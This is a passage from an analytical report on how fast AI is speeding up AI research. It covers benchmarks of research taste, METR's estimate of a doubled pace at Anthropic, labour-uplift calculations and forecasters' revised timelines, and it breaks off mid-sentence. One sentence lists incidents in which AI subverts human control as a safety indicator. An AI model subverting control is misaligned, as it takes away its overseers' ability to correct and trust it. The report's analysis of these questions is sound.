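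Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals, first alone and then in pairs, and discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

Researchers working alone agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which raised agreement to 68%. They also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. These filters left 92 pairs.

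To estimate how well people do on those pairs, they compared each preference with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The other researchers agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the models tested, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had covered

(60 − 50) ÷ (77 − 50) ≈ 37%

of the distance from chance to the researchers.

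The 37% figure is very imprecise because each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 could be anywhere from 0% to 74% of the way from chance to the human figure, before allowing for any error in that figure. A more common measure of agreement, which can be applied to only 50 of the pairs, puts the researchers at 83% and so lowers the 37% to 30%. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little computation for reasoning and 60% at its highest setting. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at long agentic tasks, scored close to chance.

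Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. With the researchers still at 77%, that would be 70% of the way. It must then have done very badly on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. If Baig and colleagues measured both figures in the same way, the overall 60% implies about

(0.60 × 92 − 0.69 × 74) ÷ 18 ≈ 23%

on those 18, or roughly four right answers. Someone who gets 23% on a two-way choice is following a rule that points the wrong way. The models seem to have rewarded proposals for sticking closely to the question, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Part of the gap in taste may therefore be a habit that companies could train away fairly easily, though 18 pairs are too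 few to be sure.

### Why 77% isn't the most a model could score

The researchers' 77% describes how often one person's view matches another's. A model could do better by predicting what researchers in general would prefer, because the quirks of individual opinions partly cancel out. Suppose that every pair has a majority view and each researcher independently holds it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both hold it or neither does:

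p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives a *p* of about 0.87, so a model that always picked the majority view would match a given researcher about 87% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than the researchers match each other. If 87% is the ceiling, Fable 5 has covered 27% of the distance from chance, rather than 37%.

The 87% figure is a limit only on agreement with these researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so nobody knows which would have produced the more useful results. A system with far better judgement than any of the ten might often disagree with them, and it would lose points each time it was right and they were wrong. TASTE can show that a model falls short of ordinary expert judgement, but it would be almost useless for detecting a model that far exceeds it.

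The filtering left TASTE with the pairs on which experts most easily agree. On closer choices, where a laboratory would most like help, people working alone agreed so rarely that there was hardly any human standard to measure a model against.

### Predicting what will work

TastyBench tests whether models can identify promising research ideas, using citations rather than opinions as the measure. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly other researchers cited them over the next 15 months. Models read short descriptions of two papers' ideas, without the results, and chose the more promising one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped.

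When Gemini read the full introduction and methods section of each paper, which often reveal how well the idea worked, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking by citations. The test's creators treated that as a rough minimum for superhuman taste, and were confident that the models hadn't reached it. They were less willing to say that the models were worse than people, partly because they hadn't tested any people. Citations also depend on who wrote the paper, its timing and luck, so even perfect judgement of the ideas would give an imperfect ranking.

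In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models and human experts could tell which of two ideas from conference papers had scored better on the same benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, their system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%. The system was a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and equipped to search for related papers. Standard models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. Chan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AI can sometimes beat experts.

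The formula for the share of the gap closed doesn't work here because the experts did slightly worse than chance, and it gives a meaningless −13. The experts showed no measurable skill, so any skill at all put the model above the human level. The model may still have had a lot of room to improve, since the same system reached 77% on the full test, which also covered other areas.

| Test | What counts as right | Best AI result | Human result |
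|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | A safety researcher's preference | 60% | 77% |
| TastyBench | How quickly a paper gained citations | Little sign of skill without the full methods | None |
| Wen and colleagues, language processing | Which idea scored better | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| TasteVal | An experiment's actual score | Half the avoidable error removed | Experts needed more compute to reach the same scores |

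In the tests that included a human result, AI did better than the experts when an experiment provided the answer and worse when the standard was expert opinion. One explanation is that companies can train models on experimental results in bulk, as Wen and colleagues did, while careful expert preferences are scarce. If so, the gap in taste could close quickly once a laboratory trains on its own records of what worked. Another explanation is that predicting a benchmark score is a narrower skill than judging whether a project is worth doing. A proposal can work as planned and still teach researchers nothing, and the experts may have been better at noticing that.

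A simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train a model only on experimental results, then test it on TASTE. If its score rose well above 60%, the skills would have much in common. If it stayed near 60%, forecasters would have reason to think that a model can predict experiments well and still lack much of what choosing research requires.

### A limit that somebody has found

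All of these tests compare AI with people, other AI or chance. For one problem, computing the Fourier transform, mathematicians can now compare the best human method with the best possible one. The transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Computing it directly from the definition takes about n² steps for n data points. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. It became one of the most widely used algorithms in computing, and for sixty years nobody found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly.

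On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. This proved that some improvement was possible, but not how much. On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for the standard linear-circuit model, which counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can use fewer. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof.

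For about a million data points (2^20), taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors, the counts are:

| Method | Operations | For 2^20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the definition | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform, 1965 | n log n | 21 million |
| Best possible, proved in 2026 | n√(log n) | 4.7 million |

By this count, Cooley and Tukey's method had covered 4.7 of the 5.4 orders of magnitude between the definition and the optimum. The remaining factor of about 4.5 grows very slowly, but without limit, as n increases. Removing it may not make any real program faster, because the formulas omit constant factors and the model leaves out rounding errors and the time a chip spends moving data.

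The case weakens the common argument that a ceiling is probably close if able people have long failed to improve on the best known method. Generations of them failed to beat n log n, mostly because the better method was hard to find. But the true limit wasn't enormously far away, so the example doesn't support the assumption that undiscovered headroom must be vast. A proof of this kind is unlikely to locate the software ceiling for a whole AI system, because nobody can write down a formula like n√(log n) for such a system or even agree on exactly what it has to do.

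### Which indicators would show headroom

Tests will probably remain only part of the evidence. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators for tracking the automation of AI research, including how much of the work AI does, how fast AI improves and whether people can still oversee it. They recommend using several indicators together because none is reliable alone. The indicators relevant to how much room is left concern different ceilings.

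| Indicator | Ceiling it bears on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research | Test ceiling; human ceiling if experts take the test too | Saturation, and few tests of judgement |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Human ceiling | Slow and expensive |
| How researchers spend their time | Human ceiling | People may move to entirely new tasks |
| Use of AI for high-stakes decisions | Human ceiling, weakly | A company may trust its AI too soon |
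| Number of researchers, division of compute, and the share of spending that goes to capital | Compute ceiling | Companies keep the figures private |

Randomised trials give the cleanest comparison, but they are getting harder to run. METR reports that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any study that measures how long a task takes. If a developer starts five agents on different tasks and goes to a meeting, it is unclear how many minutes to count toward each task.

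Records of how researchers spend their time could show the gap between AI and human judgement without anyone having to grade judgement itself. If AI took over engineering but people still spent most of their week choosing and interpreting experiments, that would suggest AI was well short of the human ceiling at those tasks. If people stopped doing that work too and progress continued at the same pace, the gap would have closed, whatever the benchmarks showed. Distinguishing this second case from one where a company had stopped checking its AI's decisions would take some care.

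Several of the other indicators, such as incidents in which AI subverts human control and lists of what AI systems have permission to do, matter for safety but are almost no help in judging how much room AI has left to improve. Staff surveys on how much more productive AI makes people are more useful, but they measure present use, and a company can get a large speed-up from AI whether that AI is near its limit or has barely begun to improve.

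The software ceiling is the hardest to track. The most useful warning sign would be a fall in the efficiency gained from a given amount of research effort, the quantity behind the estimates of *r* discussed earlier. Research effort can be measured from records of headcount and compute. To measure the efficiency gained, a company would have to regularly train a model equivalent to an older one using its newest methods, and publish how much computation it saved. If the savings shrank while labour and experiment compute kept growing, discoveries would be getting scarcer, but outsiders would still have to work out whether software was near its limit or the company was running the wrong experiments.

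## November 2026: how much AI is already speeding up AI research

A company's internal records could show that discoveries were getting scarcer well before public tests did. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to some of its records. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration.

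The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful evidence of how much room for improvement is left. Full publication might not have settled the question, because METR thinks much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

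METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic's interests were mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down.

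### One scale for many tests

METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the scale that Ho and colleagues built to estimate software progress, the index combines many tests. Each model gets one number for its ability, each test gets one for its difficulty, and a statistical fit finds the numbers that best reproduce the scores. In simplified form,

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

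A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The fit can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

The acceleration is the yearly growth of the index since October 2025 divided by its yearly growth before then. METR's main estimate is 1.9, so the index rose in one year by about as much as it would have in two at the old pace. On Ho and colleagues' scale, ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. If AECI behaves the same way, doubling the pace means gaining twice as many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute each year.

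| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | about 1.7× |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

The earlier estimate comes from one of Anthropic's model reports. The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that it did.

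METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an error. Or other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison within Anthropic more reliable. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The index is least reliable for the strongest models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that most tests were already too easy for Mythos Preview. Near a perfect score, a small difference in score implies a large difference in ability. By the formula above, going from 95% to 97% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 63%. A few errors in a test's answer key could therefore noticeably change the estimated pace.

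The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had already sped up progress on its index, and METR's baseline includes part of that faster period, so the acceleration might look larger against a longer history. But METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

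Faster progress on well-specified tasks may overstate progress in useful work. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic may have doubled its pace at producing models that pass tests, but nobody has shown that the models' usefulness in research grew at the same rate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

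METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace of research has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's contribution. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the guess.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations for the faster growth of Anthropic's index: a fluke, more training compute, unusual progress in agentic skills, and help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. A fluke also seems less likely now that newer models have kept up the pace. But METR thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the first upward bend to advances by its human researchers.

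AI's share is harder to estimate because a model's help with research affects only the scores of its successors. The October 2026 scores depend on the help that Anthropic's researchers got from earlier models, not the newest one.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the central estimate in the report's private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed that threshold.

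### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the labour uplift that could have produced METR's doubled pace.

The first step separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates in orders of magnitude add up. Suppose software supplied two thirds of the old pace and training compute one third. If training compute keeps growing as before and the total doubles, then

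2 = ⅓ + ⅔ × software acceleration

so software must improve 2.5 times as fast. If software supplied only half of the old pace, it must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2–3, since both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step uses the simple production function, in which labour and experiment compute each have an exponent of 0.5. If the growth of experiment compute hasn't changed, labour has to rise by the square of the software acceleration:

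2² = 4 and 3² = 9

The third step accounts for the easier ideas running out. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips offset this well enough to keep progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about the same rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is perhaps ten, but the estimate is very uncertain.

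Ten is a plausible size for this correction. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. It would now be 3^0.75, or about 2.3 times, ahead of where the old pace would have taken it. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 16-fold gain in efficiency means that further progress at the same pace takes 2.4 times as much research effort. By the same relationship, being 2.3 times ahead requires 1.3 times the effort, which takes 1.3², or about 1.7 times, the labour. Starting from an uplift of 2.5², that gives

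6.25 × 1.7 ≈ 10.6

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside and does everything faster, including reading and talking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

Anthropic's staff informally put the uplift from their internal models at about 12. In the same simple model, an uplift of 12 would make software improve 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.6 times as fast, not counting any slowdown as easier ideas run out. The 2.6 is inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The match between 10 and 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly good, is less impressive than it looks because Cotra's first two steps allow anything from 4 to 9 and the third could add more or less than it does here.

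### What if Anthropic also ran more experiments?

Tadepalli disputes the assumption that experiment compute kept growing as before. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company will give them more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses the formula with Greenblatt's exponents:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labour by K, and the company responds by multiplying experiment compute by K as well. Then

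K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

AI accounts for 55% of this increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, and chips for the other 45%. Applying the same split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the acceleration and chips 36%, with 20% left for everything else. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is separate from the compute researchers use for experiments.

This also greatly reduces the labour uplift needed. If both inputs grow together, software can improve 2.5 times as fast with an uplift of only 2.5. If experiment compute gets no extra boost, the same formula requires an uplift of 5.3:

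2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3

So the staff could be overestimating their uplift several times over without contradicting METR's finding about the pace.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the company the same as the last. This is probably false, because a company that wants more experiments has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli acknowledges this. According to the summary, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of experiment compute for AI's share to reach 80%.

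Public spending figures suggest that a full adjustment would have been difficult. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the long-run growth rate at fourfold a year. If experiment compute would normally have grown at that rate, an extra factor of 2.5 within one year would have required tenfold growth. Anthropic's revenue was also growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd, so its customers needed many more chips too. The company could have moved chips from training to experiments, but METR's public findings aren't detailed enough to check whether it did. AI's true share may well lie between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%.

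Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a contribution from AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI gave researchers so much to test, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too. But a forecast of what would happen on fixed chips has to leave it out. With an uplift of 2.5 and no extra experiment compute, software would improve only 1.7 times as fast:

2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7

Overall progress would then be about 1.4 times as fast as before, if software supplied two thirds of the old pace.

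Whether Anthropic added chips for experiments also affects how low the compute ceiling could be. In the CES formula, with labour and compute equally important, a substitution parameter of −1 limits software progress to twice its starting speed. If software really is improving 2.5 times as fast without extra experiment compute, that value is wrong. A parameter of −0.4 is still possible because it allows up to 5.7 times the starting speed, but reaching 2.5 times would require a labour uplift of nearly 11. If Anthropic did add chips, the maximum speed rose with them, and the doubled pace rules out far fewer parameter values.

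### What researchers report about themselves

Anthropic's staff gave much lower figures earlier in the year. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in merged code, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. It isn't clear what the fourfold estimate measures, since some employees might have counted small programs that they would not have written without AI and that could be worth very little.

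Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter standard, labour uplift. A 4x uplift means that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought at the time that an uplift that large was very unlikely.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall figure is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace is much higher. Either AI's contribution grew quickly during 2026, or the earlier guess was too low.

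Surveys may not be precise enough to show how much AI is speeding up research. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are poor at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In May, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. These workers had different jobs and tools from Anthropic's researchers, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's poll, but they suggest that answers depend heavily on who is asked and how.

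The informal figure of 12 needs the same caution. Researchers can see how quickly an agent writes code, but they can't easily tell how the same months would have gone without it. They also share an office and discuss the models, so many similar answers may come from the same few impressions.

### Trials that measure time

A randomised trial can measure how much AI speeds people up without asking them to guess. METR's first such trial, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they couldn't simply repeat it. In the follow-up, which began in August 2025, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse,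 so the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

In November 2026 METR tried a design that lets everyone use AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all the same job, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Each participant had eight hours of active work, so time when only the agents were running didn't count. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

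8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5. For Fable 5 to give an uplift of 4 to 9 over working without AI, Opus 4.6 would need to give an uplift of about 2.2 to 5. That seems possible for writing and timing code, but much less likely for a researcher's whole job.

The task also suits AI unusually well, because a participant can measure the script's running time after every change. It involves little of the judgement that METR found lacking in its other tests. Even here, the ratio of times may exaggerate the difference in results. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the running time by 58% after 4.4 hours and by 60% after eight. Fable 5 could then be 1.8 times as fast while producing a barely better script, because there was little left to gain.

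The pilot is most useful as a method. If METR repeated it with each new model on several kinds of research task, it could multiply the ratios to track how uplift grows. Tasks where the best result depends on choosing experiments well would be the most informative about headroom. The ratios might shrink on easy tasks simply because the scripts were already nearly as fast as possible, so METR would need to keep finding harder tasks.

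### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might misjudge how much of a project another copy of Claude directed.

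The jump is large, but the share doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. Suppose the 26% refers to work that people used to do, measured by how long it took them. If Claude took it over completely and people did the rest at their old speed, the uplift would be only

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To reach an uplift of 4, AI would also have to make people three times as fast at the remaining 74%. An uplift of 10 would require making them more than seven times as fast. AI assists with much of the work that people lead, so these speedups are not impossible, but a large uplift would have to come mostly from that assistance.

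The share could also rise without AI replacing anybody. If Claude made experiments so easy to run that Anthropic ran many extra ones of little value, the total would grow and Claude would lead a larger share of it. According to METR's interviews, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life".

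AI is therefore still below the level of the best human researchers in the work that matters most. The systems that doubled the pace of research relied on people for much of their direction, so AI that matched the best researchers could speed up research further, even if it never surpassed them.

### Why the present pace reveals little about the ceiling

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. This part of the assessment bears most directly on headroom, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

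The finding about experiment compute is compatible with a shortage of chips. Barlark's summary quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". According to Tadepalli, compute won't hold Anthropic back in the coming year because the company can buy more. With a fixed stock of chips, the same researcher might soon run out of useful things to do.

Returns to research effort can also fall while progress speeds up. If labour uplift rises from 2 to 10 in a year, software can improve faster even though each discovery takes more work than the last. Outsiders can't check whether this is happening, because the estimates of both progress and effort are uncertain or redacted.

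If METR is nevertheless right and the doubled pace lasts another year, there must be at least a year's worth of software progress left at that pace. That would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) (⅔ × 2.5), assuming effective compute used to grow by one OOM a year, with two thirds of that from software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the software limit is 6 to 16 OOMs beyond the point of full automation, so another year at the doubled pace would be compatible with their whole range.

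In their model, the returns to research, *r*, fall steadily to zero at the limit. The model shows how late a difference between limits would appear. In every case in the table, *r* starts at 1.2, their median, and the first doubling takes 100 days.

| Distance to the limit | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 114 days | 244 | beyond the limit | | |
| 3 OOMs | 95 days | 98 | 112 | 147 | 234 |
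| 12 OOMs | 90 days | 83 | 78 | 74 | 71 |

A limit one OOM away slows progress almost at once, so a year of rising speed is good evidence against it. Limits 3 and 12 OOMs away are hard to tell apart at first. Software becomes eight times as efficient after 293 days with the nearer limit and 273 days with the farther one, a difference of only 7%. METR's interval for the change in pace, 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to show such a small difference.

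The difference is obvious by the sixth doubling, which takes the company with the nearer limit 234 days and the other company 71. But after that doubling, software is 64 times as efficient as at the start, and the company with the nearer limit has used up 1.8 of its 3 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. If returns held up until just before the limit, instead of falling steadily, the warning would come even later.

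## December 2025 to December 2026: how forecasters changed their minds

Within days of METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters brought forward their dates for automated AI research, some by years. The AI Futures Project's revisions are the easiest to trace, because the group had published its estimates and reasons since April 2025, when it released *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI takes over all the coding at a fictional company around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

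For the rest of 2025 the group's own dates got later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, already expected events to run somewhat behind it when it came out. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists Kokotajlo's later statements:

| Date of statement | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
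| November 2025 | about 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The group's December 2025 model forecast full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than its predecessor, which had put it in 2027 or 2028. The shift came more from changes to the model than from anything the forecasters had learned about AI in the meantime. The main change was that they now expected AI to speed up research much less before it could do all the coding.

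Eli Lifland, another co-author, got a date of late 2030 from the model, then moved it to 2032 by judgement. Lifland thought the model probably had unnoticed mistakes and that a shortage of data might slow progress.

### Earlier dates again

The direction reversed in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

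Most of the reasons concerned METR's time horizon. Newer data suggested to Kokotajlo that it was doubling every 4 months, and to Lifland every 4.5 months. Both had previously assumed 5.5 months. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

By a rough calculation, about three quarters of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came from faster measured growth, and a quarter from lowering the required horizon from three working years to one. Starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours, three working years (about 6,000 hours) are 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months. Kokotajlo's actual date was earlier than this calculation gives because the group's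 model allows the doublings to speed up.

The forecasters also checked their scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, full coding automation comes roughly 20 months after publication and superintelligence roughly 32 months after it. At 65% of the pace, these become

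20 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 31 months

32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months

so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, newer data had raised the 65% to about 75%.

A writer on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's help to researchers had reached only 17% of the level the scenario predicted, and that test scores and data-centre construction were raising the average. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is fair evidence of AI's general usefulness, but the scenario's ending depends on AI speeding up research, where progress was far behind the prediction.

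In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore gave most weight to a new method, based on how much AI speeds up coding. They assumed that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made coding 2 times as fast, that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast, and that the excess over one doubled every 5 months:

(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or about 4.2 doublings

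That takes 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested faster growth, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo thought the staff probably overestimated their gains, and he chose 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027.

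The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found that this method, the time horizon and the coding speed-up all gave nearly the same date, and became a little more confident in the forecast. But one person had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement supported the forecast less than it seemed to. The August post also clarified that the forecasts assume companies go as fast as they technically can, which earlier posts had left vague.

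### November 2026: a 1.7-fold acceleration

Less than three months later, METR's report gave the group a result that its model had treated as very unlikely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wanted to know how much faster progress had become because of AI alone. With METR's pace of 1.9, and 80% of the increase due to AI, the answer is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

With AI's share still at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a result between 1.2 and 2.6. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the forecasters acknowledged that a published curve supports the 1.9, but that outsiders have much less evidence for the 80% and for the 1.7 that depends on it.

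Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026. The *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach it until about April 2027. Reality had lagged furthest behind the scenario on this measure, but now seemed to be five months ahead. It still seemed to be behind on other measures. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the scenario implies task lengths more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies.

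In December 2025, the group had moved its dates later because it expected little acceleration before coding was fully automated, and Lifland had moved them later still to allow for unknown mistakes. If METR is right, the biggest mistake was expecting progress to be too slow.

All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This is AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world, if the humans had to work without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of it before 2029. The group reached its new date by several routes:

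| Method | Arrival | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further acceleration |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further acceleration |
| Growth in AI's effect on research with each point of the capability index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
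| Staff estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, but growth could be faster than exponential |
| Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, matched to METR's finding | February 2027 | Relies on a model that had just failed |

Several of these methods use Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of them, so their agreement counts for less than six separate results would.

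The February date came from running the existing model many times with randomly chosen inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 4% of runs would be kept. In the typical run that was kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and automation then sped up AI progress.

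In such a run, AI goes from matching the median researcher to matching the best one in about five months. In 2025 Greenblatt had allowed two years for roughly the same gap, which would still take one year at twice the pace. The group also tried keeping only the runs that showed a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, its estimate of the actual acceleration by then. This moved the predicted date later, because the remaining runs had climbed less steeply.

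Filtering in this way assumes that the model has the right structure and merely had the wrong inputs. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the structure, and thought that if it was wrong the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration was 20%. With 4% as the chance under the right structure, the probability that the structure is wrong rises from 10% to

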